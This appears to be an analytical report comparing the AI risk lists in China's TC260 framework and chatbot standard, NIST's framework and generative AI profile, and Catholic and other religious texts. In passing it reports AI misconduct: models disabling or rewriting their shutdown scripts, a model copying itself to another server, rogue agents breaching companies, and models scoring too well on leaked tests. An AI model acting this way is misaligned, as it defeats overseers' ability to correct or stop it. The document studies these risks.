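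A provider must check for these risks at several stages. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, it takes a random sample. It may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means containing a risk from the first four groups. It samples the data again after collection, with the same limit. Even if the source passes, the provider must filter all the data before training.

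The provider then tests the model's answers. One method is to build a bank of questions likely to provoke risky output, use it to improve the model, and test again after every upgrade. The main measure is the "qualified rate", the share of sampled answers that contain none of the 31 risks, which must be at least 90%. Under the standard's definition, an answer that insults people from one province counts the same as one that calls for overthrowing the government.

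The standard requires a chatbot to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal or unhealthy content, and to answer all others, so a provider cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. It also requires providers to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Scientific knowledge and mainstream perception usually agree on scientific questions, but an answer to a disputed historical question could match mainstream perception and still be false.

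None of the five groups is devoted to CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Instructions for making nerve gas would probably fail the test as terrorism or as content that another law forbids. The test samples what a model writes, so a model that copied itself to another server would pass if its answers were acceptable. The standard requires providers to look for backdoors and security holes, but these are mostly ways for outsiders to tamper with a model.

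### What is binding

The framework, the standard and the regulations differ in legal force. TC260's framework is guidance, but regulators may use it as a benchmark when supervising companies, Wen Yuheng told China Central Television in an interview excerpted by China Daily. The "T" in GB/T 45654 stands for *tuijian* ("recommended"), while mandatory national standards use the prefix GB alone.

Binding duties come from laws and regulations. The most important for chatbots are the interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They prohibit the political content in the first group above, as well as discrimination and violations of other people's rights. A provider whose public service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. GB/T 45654 is meant to support this filing process, so a provider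 that ignores the recommended standard may struggle to meet the compulsory rules.

CSET's translators doubt that the authorities can fully enforce the stricter requirements, such as getting people's consent before training on their personal information. Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly, which leaves little time for such checks.

The rules on more extreme dangers are weaker. China's revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new legal requirements in it. The newsletter also reported that new guidelines for AI emergencies only briefly mention risks from the most advanced models. In May 2026, the internet regulator issued more specific joint guidelines on AI agents. Under these guidelines, according to The Straits Times, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour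 by agents, and users should keep the final decision.

China's more binding AI documents therefore cover a narrower range of risks. The framework covers human survival, weapons and jobs, but a company that wants to launch a chatbot mainly has to show that its answers are acceptable. This may change, because Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States will with NIST's. China's standards for labelling AI-generated content are already binding.

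### Safety or censorship?

The Chinese authorities present the political categories as ordinary law applied to a new medium. Chinese law already prohibits inciting subversion or separatism online, and a chatbot that reaches millions of users can spread such material faster than a website. The interim measures list national security and the public interest among their purposes. GB/T 45654 mainly concerns services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities", according to its drafters, who thus openly treat influence over opinion as the thing that needs managing.

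Critics, including human rights and press freedom groups, call this censorship. They argue that the political categories protect the government from its citizens, and that officials can apply phrases such as "damaging the country's image" to any unwelcome fact. Their usual example is a chatbot that accurately describes how the army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989. Sheehan and Singer use milder language, but they too list control of the information environment among the Communist Party concerns that the framework reflects.

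Critics dispute only some of the risks in this group. Many democracies also ban incitement to terrorism or ethnic hatred. The critics' case is strongest against categories such as "damaging the country's image", under which a true and peaceful statement can count as a risk. No European or American regulator would accept the argument that such a statement endangers the public.

The common list of risks, the MIT taxonomy, has no subdomain for harm to a government's authority, so a scorer would have to record "inciting subversion of state power" separately, as with the religious concerns about idolatry. The taxonomy does count automated censorship as a harm, under "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". A Chinese provider that trains its model to avoid forbidden political subjects is therefore reducing a risk named in China's standards while creating one that the MIT taxonomy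 lists.

### The state as a user of AI

Neither GB/T 45654 nor the framework's principles limit what the state itself may do with AI. The standard covers organisations and individuals who provide generated content to the public. That would include a ministry that offered a public chatbot, but not a police force that used AI to follow people through a city or an army that used it to choose targets. The scope clause leaves these uses out without mentioning the police or the army, whereas Article 2 of the EU AI Act states its exclusions.

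The framework has a wider scope, but none of its three classes of risk is about official power, and none of its five principles limits what officials may do. TC260 assigns safety responsibilities to developers, service providers and users, and gives the government the job of supervising them. A police force could count as a user, and the general warnings about misuse could then apply to it. TC260 presents the government as a protector of people's rights and national security, and the only states it describes as a source of danger are foreign ones that restrict exports.

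The earlier versions, 1.0 and 2.0, seem to have been similar. Neither Sheehan and Singer nor Geopolitechs mentions state surveillance or military use when describing the risks they cover. These summaries may have omitted something, but Sheehan and Singer's is detailed enough to include emotional dependence on chatbots, and a Chinese government warning about the state's own surveillance would have been notable enough to mention.

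The EU AI Act restricts live facial recognition by police, though with wide exceptions. Neither the framework nor GB/T 45654 gives Chinese citizens a comparable rule to cite if they object to police use of AI.

Chinese officials do discuss the dangers of military AI elsewhere. In September 2026, Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, urged governments to approach it cautiously to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race. The government's arms control white paper also raised the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, although Concordia AI noted that it did not address other AI-related CBRN risks or cyberattacks. TC260, a cybersecurity committee, could therefore be leaving military AI to diplomats. The omission of domestic surveillance is harder to explain this way, since TC260 works under the internet regulator and already writes about personal data,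 privacy and the abuse of AI.

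## Which risks does the US NIST framework name, and which are missing?

Unlike TC260's framework, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) does not classify risks. It describes a process organisations can use to find and manage their own risks, and seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. NIST first published a list of risks in July 2024, in its companion profile on generative AI. A year later, under a new president, the White House told NIST to remove three subjects from the framework.

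### A process for finding risks

The process has four functions, which NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a hospital might want to buy a system that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first. Under "govern", it writes policies and names the people responsible for AI risks. Under "map", it describes what the system is for and whom it might affect, estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, and decides how much risk it will tolerate. Under "measure", it tests the system, for instance by comparing error rates for young and old patients. Under "manage", it ranks the risks and chooses whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. The hospital should repeat these steps as the system and its uses change.

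The seven characteristics are the qualities to test for in an AI system. As NIST describes it, a trustworthy system works accurately and consistently, does not endanger people, and withstands attacks and mishaps. Outsiders can learn how it was built and who answers for it, and users can understand its results. It also protects privacy and treats people fairly, which includes managing harmful bias.

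An appendix to the NIST framework on how AI differs from ordinary software names risks such as unrepresentative training data, failures that are hard to predict in large models, and the environmental impact of computing. But the framework sets no acceptable level of risk, so two hospitals could follow it carefully, find the same danger and make opposite decisions.

This design makes it hard to show that the framework omits anything. NIST asks users to consider effects on individuals, communities, organisations, society and the planet, which could cover almost any harm in the MIT taxonomy. A defender can fairly say that a careful organisation would have found any missing risk while mapping, but this shifts responsibility for omissions from NIST to the organisation, which may prefer not to look. For example, a company that sells companion chatbots has little incentive to record that its customers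 are losing their friends. NIST also asks users to document the risks they cannot measure, but it has no power to inspect what they write.

The NIST framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI are all properties of a system, so they lead users to notice errors, leaks, bias and accidents. A translation system could have all seven and still put translators out of work, and the better it works, the more likely that becomes. Users may also miss harms that add up across organisations, because each organisation assesses only its own systems. An insurer that replaces twelve clerks barely affects national employment, and no insurer has to count the jobs the others cut.

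### The twelve risks of generative AI

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile, names twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the document.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for such weapons |
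| Confabulation | Confident false statements that mislead users |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, stereotypes, advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks, unauthorised use or re-identification of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Damage to ecosystems from heavy use of computing |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, outputs that are too alike |
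| Human-AI configuration | Overreliance, emotional entanglement, treating AI as human, or needless aversion to it |
| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact and opinion; large-scale misinformation and disinformation |
| Information security | Easier hacking with AI, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material; intimate images of adults without their consent |
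| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable or poorly vetted data, models and software from suppliers |

NIST focused on risks that had "an existing empirical evidence base" at the time of writing. It did not consider "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI [generative AI] systems". This scope exclusion is unusual because it depends on the state of the evidence. NIST explains why it left these risks out but does not name them.

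NIST did not apply the rule consistently. Its description of the CBRN risk begins "In the future". NIST cites research that found language models helped only minimally more than a search engine in planning a biological attack, and it concedes that existing tools lacked some of the capabilities it describes. NIST defines risk as a combination of likelihood and magnitude, so it may have kept the CBRN risk because the harm would be so great. But it could have included loss of control for the same reason.

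The profile's recommendations have a narrower focus than its list of risks. The public working group that advised NIST concentrated on four subjects: governance, testing before release, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (records of where content came from). As a result, dozens of the suggested actions concern information integrity and only four concern environmental impacts. One of the four is to measure or estimate the energy and water a model uses in training and deployment. NIST goes further than the EU AI Act by including water, but only the EU's rule is binding.

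### Five risks outside the list, or barely on it

NIST does not list loss of control among its twelve risks, but it recommends several measures that would help against it. In the 2023 framework, NIST calls for the ability to shut down or modify systems that deviate from their intended function. It also says that development and deployment should stop if "catastrophic risks are present", until the organisation can manage them. NIST does not define a catastrophic risk and leaves the judgment to the developer, but TC260 gives developers no comparable instruction about when to stop. The 2024 profile adds a plan for halting development and criteria for deactivating a system.

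These recommendations address a risk that NIST does not name. The omission still matters because someone who plans to switch off a faulty product will probably assume that it stays off. None of the suggested actions deals with a model that rewrites its own shutdown script, as in the incidents TC260 cites.

Under its own evidence rule, NIST can no longer justify leaving out the risk of rogue AI agents. The White House completed a testing scheme for advanced models in August 2026, only weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). NIST wrote in 2024 that future updates might add risks.

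In the profile, NIST mentions job loss but suggests no action to address it. It lists labour markets among the things that generative AI can affect beyond a single organisation, and notes in a footnote that few studies had yet examined the effect. NIST partly explains the omission in an appendix, where it says that gaps in measurement make economic and long-term effects hard to estimate. The 2023 framework treats the replacement of people mainly as a testing problem, because an organisation needs to know how well humans did a task to judge an AI system that takes it over.

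Neither text names concentration of power. The nearest idea is "algorithmic monoculture", in which many employers or lenders rely on the same model and therefore make the same mistakes. NIST's concern there is the spread of failures rather than any influence the model's owner may gain. It also advises organisations to check their contracts for terms that would let a supplier arbitrarily cut off a critical AI service. This protects a business from its supplier, but it doesn't protect citizens from a company or government with too much power.

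NIST does not mention military use, which the EU's legislators addressed explicitly. NIST calls the framework "use-case agnostic", so an army could apply it to a targeting system. But the definition of safety that NIST adopts is a poor fit for weapons, because it requires that a system not endanger human life, health or property under defined conditions, and weapons are designed to endanger them. In the profile, NIST treats national security as something that AI might threaten. It suggests that organisations consult national security professionals when a system raises such risks, but does not discuss the risks of the armed forces' own AI.

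The profile covers emotional dependence, which the 2023 framework does not discuss, more fully than the EU AI Act does. NIST describes the danger in only one sentence but addresses it again in the suggested actions. These suggest that a developer consider emotional entanglement when deciding how risky a system is, and keep track of features that make the system seem human, such as mentions of feelings. They also suggest considering users' attachment before withdrawing a product. A lonely user may be hurt most when the company shuts the chatbot down, and the suggestions would at least make the company consider that harm. However, they set no limit on how attached it may encourage people to become.

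### The instruction of July 2025

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* told NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

The 2023 framework names only one of these subjects. NIST asks organisations to prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when they manage AI risks, and it recommends demographically diverse teams in several places, saying that they notice more problems. The framework does not use the terms "misinformation" or "climate change", although it refers repeatedly to the environment and the planet. Removing these subjects would require much more cutting in the 2024 profile, which discusses misinformation under information integrity and carbon emissions under environmental impacts.

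The effect of the instruction therefore depends on how NIST reads it. The White House named the framework, but it is unclear whether that includes the profile. On a narrow reading, the framework would lose some passages about diversity and perhaps some about the environment. It could still include fairness, because an organisation can test a hiring tool for bias without having a diversity policy. If NIST also revised the profile, two of the twelve risks would shrink or disappear, and the section on bias might also change.

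By August 2026, more than a year after the White House's instruction, NIST had not published a revision. In June, its *AI Risk Management Framework* page had a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised" and still listed the 2024 profile. In August, NIST had a similar notice on its AI resource site and repeated the instruction directly above the old executive summary, which still contained warnings about inequitable outcomes and harm to the planet. The newest addition was an April 2026 concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

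Companies that use the framework can therefore still follow the original text. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, warned that after the revision, companies might have to supplement the framework if they wanted to keep protecting against the deleted risks.

### The case for the deletions, and against

The administration's stated reason is free speech. In the Action Plan, the White House argues that AI will shape how people learn, work and follow the news, so government policy must not interfere with free expression. It wants federal agencies to buy AI that reflects truth rather than "social engineering agendas". The implied objection to the word "misinformation" is that a government that urges companies to fight it may end up deciding which opinions count as false. The worry has some basis, since China's chatbot standard directs providers to bring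 answers closer to "mainstream perception".

The argument fits the other two subjects less well. Neither measuring a data centre's electricity use nor asking people from different backgrounds to test a product restricts anyone's speech. The administration also accepts that some false content is dangerous. The law firm Paul Hastings notes that the same plan calls malicious deepfakes a growing threat to individuals and institutions and warns that people could use fabricated evidence to manipulate court cases.

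Critics had objected to the change of direction before the plan came out. In March 2025, NIST sent a new agreement to members of a research consortium it works with, according to an unsigned article, *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*. The old agreement had encouraged them to help find and fix discrimination by gender, race, age or wealth. NIST dropped this from the new one, along with work on labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin, and asked one group for testing tools "to expand America's global AI position". The article counters the administration by arguing that biased models directly harm their users, especially minorities and poorer people. If so, bias is a product defect regardless of one's view of diversity policies.

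Deleting a few references would probably do less damage to the NIST framework than to one built as a list of risks. A bank that maps its risks honestly can discover that its credit model disadvantages older women even if NIST no longer prompts it to look. The deletions would matter more for organisations that treat the text as a checklist, although NIST tells them not to, and for those that would rather not find the problem.

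### What the government's testing centre looks for

NIST also has a small centre that tests advanced models. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The centre's recent public work is about national security. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre. The answers could help someone make a useful material or a harmful one. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the company asked the government which security-related area to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

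Scale ran the test on about 30 models. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered anyway. Scale's researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected one. A correct answer is not enough to produce a working chemical weapon, but such evidence was scarce when NIST wrote the CBRN section of its profile.

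Hacking is the other clear federal priority. Stanciuc reports that the voluntary scheme of August 2026 tests the hacking abilities of advanced American models. Both priorities correspond to risks among the twelve, CBRN information and information security. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a separate NIST platform for measuring how well models perform in selected areas.

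Outsiders can't easily find out whether the centre tests for anything else, such as loss of control or discrimination. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the August scheme. In November, ABC News (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader, that it had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. A bill that a House committee advanced in June would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That might make it harder for a president to redirect the centre's work.

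Outside experts have criticised both the tests and the secrecy. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems and of the way the United States governs new risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to trust institutions about high-stakes AI without evidence it can verify. Scale's executive told FedScoop that models learn from widely distributed tests and then score too well on them, which is a good reason to keep test questions private. But the government could publish the list of risks it tests for without revealing any questions.

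## Which risks do religious documents name, and which are missing?

NIST limited its 2024 list to risks already supported by evidence. Religious writers start from a view of what a human being is, and treat anything about AI that conflicts with that view as a risk. They can therefore object to a chatbot that works perfectly and has satisfied users. They say much less than the Chinese or American authorities about hacking, weapons design and models that deceive their testers.

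Two Catholic texts are central. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) is a note by two of its offices, one for doctrine and one for culture and education. Pope Francis approved it two weeks before its release, according to the US bishops' conference (USCCB) article *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*. *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) is the first encyclical of Francis's successor, Leo XIV. It carries more authority than the note because an encyclical is a pope's own formal teaching. Leo restated the encyclical's main points to a gathering of AI researchers and other experts on 30 October 2026 (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*).

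### The risks in the two Catholic texts

*Antiqua et Nova* has numbered paragraphs, which makes its risks easy to locate:

| Subject | Risks that the Vatican names | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Valuing people for what they can do; reducing them to data | 34, 94 |
| Truth | Invented facts, deepfakes, a public that no longer trusts what it sees | 86–88 |
| Relationships | Isolation; children who treat people like chatbots; simulated companionship | 58–63 |
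| Work | Loss of skills, automated surveillance, job losses, labour that loses its economic value | 67–70 |
| War | Autonomous weapons, arms races, weaker human responsibility for killing | 99–102 |
| Concentrated power | A few companies that steer opinion and keep most of the gains | 53, 64 |
| Environment | Energy and water use, carbon emissions | 96 |
| AI as a person | Passing AI off as human; believing that it feels empathy | 59–62 |
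| AI as an idol | Looking to a machine for the meaning that believers find in God | 104–105 |

The Vatican document also covers more familiar subjects: discrimination and new forms of poverty (paragraph 52), health care that favours the rich (paragraph 76), and privacy and surveillance (paragraphs 90 to 93). One reason it gives for protecting privacy is that a state could watch believers to control how they practise their faith. None of the government frameworks includes this reason.

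In *Magnifica Humanitas*, the pope takes up several of the same subjects. His October address links each of its five points to paragraphs of the encyclical:

- People decide how AI develops, and they must sometimes reject an application (97, 104).
- AI systems have no body, feelings or experience, so they are tools and not persons (99).
- Humans must keep effective control over decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, and AI must be "disarmed" (110, 198–200).
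- The benefits of AI must reach the people most in need, and not only a privileged few (71–72, 161).
- The world needs institutions that can oversee AI, hold people accountable and provide remedies for harm (64, 105, 107).

### From a view of the person to a list of harms

*Antiqua et Nova* begins its argument with the meaning of "intelligence". AI researchers often define intelligence by performance, so that a machine counts as intelligent if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. The Vatican replies that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, and takes a dozen paragraphs to describe that person. It says that human beings are bodies as well as souls, that they develop through relationships with each other and with God, that they naturally want to know the truth, and that God has given them the earth to look after.

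Most of the risks follow from this description. If people become themselves through relationships, a technology that draws them away from each other harms them even when they enjoy it. False content also harms people it doesn't deceive, because people look for the truth together and need to trust one another to do so.

The least familiar risk, in paragraph 34, is that calling machines intelligent can lead people to value one another by the tasks they can perform. Suppose an employer calls a machine intelligent because it does an accountant's job as well as the accountant. The employer has then accepted that intelligence consists of performing tasks. By that measure, an unconscious patient has no intelligence, and a woman with dementia has less each year. Anyone who also values people for their intelligence will end up valuing these two less than others. The Vatican calls this way of thinking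 "functionalist" and answers that a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God, so no loss of ability can reduce it.

The harm in this example is a change in how people regard one another. It could spread through a society even if no AI system leaked data, gave a wrong answer or discriminated against anyone, so an auditor would have nothing to record.

Social scoring shows the same difference. The EU AI Act bans it only when it leads to unfair treatment. The Vatican shares this concern about unfairness and notes that prejudice can contaminate the data. It also argues that people can change, and that an algorithm that judges them by their past leaves no room for mercy or forgiveness. This objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate score, since a reformed thief might lose a job he deserves because of a correct record.

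Readers who don't believe in God can accept much of this. Many secular philosophers also think that human worth doesn't depend on ability, and that friendship matters for more than the pleasure it gives. Turning the argument into rules is harder. A regulator who wanted to protect people from functionalist thinking would need to say which products cause it and how much is too much, and the Vatican gives no way to decide either. Its claims about individual harm can also seem paternalistic, since an adult who is happy with his chatbot may reasonably ask who is entitled to tell him he is worse off.

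### Damage to relationships

The Vatican accepts that AI can help people connect with each other, but it is concerned about AI that takes the place of other people. In paragraph 63 it describes people who turn to AI for companionship or emotional bonds, and says AI can only simulate the relationships through which a person matures.

The widower who gradually gives up his friends for a polite, honest chatbot is a hard case under the EU AI Act but a clear one for the Vatican. In its view, he has exchanged people who could know him for a machine that cannot, and that is a loss whether or not he feels lonely.

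Better technology would not change this verdict, because the Vatican holds that empathy means grasping what another person is living through, and that emotions involve the body. Chatbots can already produce sympathetic sentences, and later ones may find more suitable words than most friends would. On the Vatican's view, more convincing chatbots would make matters worse, because more people would mistake the simulation for real empathy.

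The Vatican pays particular attention to children, suggesting that a child who grows up with chatbots may learn to treat people in a "transactional manner", as sources of answers. Such a child might see a teacher as a dispenser of information and miss the example and guidance a good teacher offers. Psychologists could test this claim, unlike the one about empathy, for instance by following children who use chatbots a lot and children who rarely do.

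The same concern appears in the passages on medicine. A patient who deals with a machine instead of a nurse may get correct advice and still be lonelier in illness. The Vatican is unusually strict about treatment decisions, which it says must stay with human beings and never be delegated to AI. The EU AI Act, by contrast, lets hospitals use many high-risk medical systems if they pass an assessment and have human oversight.

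The Vatican also says that nobody should ever misrepresent AI as a person, and that doing so to commit fraud is a grave wrong. This overlaps with the EU's transparency rules, but the Vatican objects to ordinary technical language as well. In its view, developers who say that a model "understands" or "thinks" blur the line between human and machine, even if every user knows what the product is. A label on the chat window would satisfy Article 50 of the EU AI Act but would not solve this problem.

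### AI as an idol

In the Bible, idolatry means giving something made by people the worship owed to God. The Vatican applies the idea to AI in two places. The first is at the end of the passage on companionship, where it warns that people who replace relationships with technology may be left with "a lifeless image". It cites Psalm 106, about the golden calf that the Israelites worshipped in the desert, and the opening of Paul's letter to the Romans, about people who exchanged the glory of God for images. The Vatican thus treats a companion chatbot as a possible idol as well as a possible cause of loneliness.

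The second place is near the end of the note, where the Vatican writes that some people are tempted to look to AI for meaning as societies lose their connection with God. It says AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Old Testament, which had mouths but could not speak. It also argues that people who worship AI are worshipping humanity, because humans built the machine and wrote the material it learned from. In *Antiqua et Nova*, its guide to the note, the Catholic organisation CAPP-USA calls this perhaps the note's most urgent warning.

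The MIT taxonomy's nearest subdomain is overreliance, but the two ideas are far apart. A woman might ask an AI system what to do whenever she faces a moral choice, get excellent advice, and live a better life. An engineer would have no reason to say that she trusts the system too much, since the trust is deserved. A priest could still object that she has stopped listening to her conscience and to God, and the quality of the advice would not answer that objection.

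The Vatican criticises what Pope Francis called the "technocratic paradigm", the belief that technology alone can solve all the world's problems. A person can hold this belief without worshipping anything. For example, a government minister who expects AI to end poverty, and therefore sees no need for anyone to share their wealth, would fit the description.

Developers cannot test a model for idolatry, because the fault lies in the user's attitude. The Vatican therefore advises believers on how to live and does not ask companies for a safeguard. A company could still make the problem worse, for example by advertising a chatbot as all-knowing.

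### Work, power, war and the environment

The Vatican is more direct about jobs than either the EU or NIST. It states that AI is already removing the need for some jobs, and that human labour may lose its economic value as AI improves. TC260 makes a similar point in China's framework, but the two differ over what a worker loses. The Vatican describes work as a path to personal growth and a part of social life. If a translation agency replaced a translator with AI and gave her a pension equal to her salary, an economist might record no harm to her, but on the Vatican's view the pension would cover only some of her loss. The Vatican concludes that technological progress should not aim to replace more and more human work.

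The Vatican also objects to how AI affects people who keep their jobs. These workers often have to keep up with the machine's pace, submit to automated monitoring and do more repetitive work, even though companies promise that AI will take over the dull tasks.

It fills a gap in the government frameworks by addressing concentrated power. Paragraph 53 says that a few powerful companies control the main AI applications, and that nobody can fully oversee the enormous datasets behind them. These companies could therefore use AI to steer public opinion in their own interest, in ways that are hard to notice. Paragraph 64 adds that the large AI companies may keep the value that AI creates, while the businesses that use it gain little. In October, Leo XIV criticised people who see AI development merely as a race, because they tend to forget those left behind.

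The environmental passage is short. The Vatican says that AI consumes vast amounts of energy and water, and that terms like "the cloud" make people forget the machines and cables involved. It calls for sustainable solutions but suggests no limit, and it doubts that better technology will be enough unless people also change how they live.

Both popes have spoken more firmly about war. Francis told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Leo recalled those words in his October address and urged governments due to meet in Geneva the following month to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

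Most of these passages would score low on Hung and colleagues' three-point scale because they set out no procedures. The scale does not suit them well, since six paragraphs on relationships are far more than a brief mention but give a company almost no practical guidance. The exceptions are the flat prohibitions, such as the one on delegating treatment decisions.

### Rights and personhood for machines

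In the October address, Leo XIV rejected proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood. *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the English text of the address. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, attended the meeting and endorsed all five of the pope's points.

Companies are legal persons even though they have no minds, so they can own property, sign contracts and appear in court. Some lawyers have proposed a similar status for AI systems that act with little supervision. The pope objects that this could obscure human responsibility and leave victims to confront "a faceless entity". If an AI agent with legal personhood managed a block of flats and wrongly evicted a family, the family might have to sue the agent, which owns nothing, while the company that built it and the landlord who used it both denied responsibility.

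This practical argument does not depend on the pope's claim that AI systems do not feel joy or pain, because an owner might also use a machine that could suffer to avoid responsibility. But it counts only against making AI systems answerable in place of people, not against every kind of legal protection. Many countries forbid cruelty to animals without holding the animals liable for the harm they cause. If AI systems could suffer, a similar law could protect them without releasing anyone from responsibility.

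The case against such protection therefore depends entirely on the claim that AI has no experiences. The pope makes this claim without qualification in *Magnifica Humanitas*, and the Vatican earlier wrote that AI can perform tasks but cannot think. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could be conscious.

Leo's fifth point was that people already know many of the right ethical principles but lack institutions, especially international ones, that can apply them. The Associated Press took its headline from this point in *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). Leo asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability. His language here is closer to that of regulators than most of *Antiqua et Nova* is, although he did not propose a particular body or say what powers it should have.

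### Other traditions

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is the closest document to a common religious position. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, launched it in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed in January 2023. The Archbishop of Canterbury signed in 2024, as did leaders of Asian religions, including Buddhists, at a ceremony in Hiroshima that July.

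The Rome Call commits its signatories to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. All except inclusion closely resemble items on NIST's list of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The six principles do not include idolatry or the loss of human relationships. A text that a software company, a rabbi and a Buddhist monk can all sign will probably leave out the concerns distinctive to each of them, so the Rome Call is a poor guide to what religious people fear from AI.

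Protestant statements are closer to the Vatican's reasoning. In June 2023, delegates to the annual meeting of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on AI. They said human dignity should be central to any rules for the technology, and that people have value because they bear God's image, not because of what they contribute. They also urged people to use AI honestly and never for deceit, unjust gain or the accumulation of power. The resolution does not bind individual churches.

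The denomination's public policy arm had published a more detailed text in 2019, *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. Like the Vatican, it says that work matters for more than money. It adds that people should not use AI as a reason to move towards lives of pure leisure, even if society becomes rich enough to allow it. The statement also says that AI may reduce the loss of life in war, and accepts its use in lethal action if humans oversee or review it. Leo also demands human oversight, but wants governments to ban lethal autonomous weapons altogether.

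Judaism has no central authority comparable to the pope. In 2019, a committee of the Conservative movement in the United States approved one of the more thorough rabbinical studies, Daniel Nevins's *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*. Nevins asks questions that hardly arise in the Catholic texts, such as whether a Jew is responsible if a machine does forbidden work for him on the Sabbath, and whether a robot can carry out a religious duty. The risk is that a believer might break God's law, or fail to fulfil it, by handing a task to a machine. Nevins also considers whether an artificial agent could ever count as a person.

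Muslim support for the Rome Call came through the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, whose president, Abdallah bin Bayyah, is a prominent scholar of Islamic law. Muslim writers on technology often describe human beings as God's stewards on earth, who must answer for what they do with it. This leads to conclusions about responsibility and the environment similar to the Vatican's. The ban on idolatry is at least as central to Islam as to Christianity, so Muslims would need little explanation of the warning about AI as an idol.

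Buddhists have less reason to draw a sharp line between persons and tools. Most Buddhist schools deny that people have a permanent soul and extend moral concern to every being that can suffer. In conversations with scientists published as *Gentle Bridges* (Hayward and Varela, 1992), the Dalai Lama did not rule out that a computer might one day become a basis for consciousness. His remark is not doctrine, but it is hard to reconcile with Leo's position, and a Buddhist who took it seriously would have to regard AI welfare as a real question.

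### What the texts leave out

The Vatican says little about the dangers that dominate discussions of the most advanced models. In its passage on war, it mentions that some researchers see AI as an "existential risk" to whole regions or to humanity, and says this deserves serious attention. It considers deliberate misuse of AI more pressing. Its reason, quoted in the USCCB article, is that past atrocities are enough to cause deep concern about how people might abuse the technology.

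This warning is broad enough to include a terrorist who uses a model to design a virus, but the Vatican does not describe that case or discuss AI-assisted hacking. It asks that algorithms be "secure" and robust without describing what an attacker might do. *Antiqua et Nova* discusses deepfakes at length but does not mention keeping weapons data out of training, which TC260 recommends.

Testing receives a little more attention. The Vatican quotes Francis as saying that people should evaluate new technologies against the criteria of human dignity and fraternity before using them. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for evaluation before release, but there is no test for fraternity comparable to measuring whether a model answers dangerous chemistry questions. The Vatican also does not say who should carry out the evaluation or what should happen if a product fails.

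The Vatican discusses people who use AI to deceive and models that invent facts without anyone intending it, but not models that mislead their developers. This risk is missing because the Vatican's view of machines leaves little room for it. In paragraph 45 it writes that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". The incidents that TC260 cites, such as models disabling a shutdown script, fit this view poorly. A defender could say that such a model is still pursuing an assigned goal, such as a high score, by a route that nobody wanted, but even if that is right, the model would be no easier to control.

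The note comes closest to addressing loss of control in the same paragraph. The Vatican concedes that as models learn more independently, people may become less able to make sure that AI serves human purposes. It asks how to prevent this but does not answer. Leo came nearer to an answer in October, when he said that a reliable system is worth more than an extremely powerful one whose consequences people cannot foresee or control. His audience would have welcomed the point. According to Marcus, the AI researcher Stuart Russell had argued at a private meeting earlier that day that the industry's current path is untenable.

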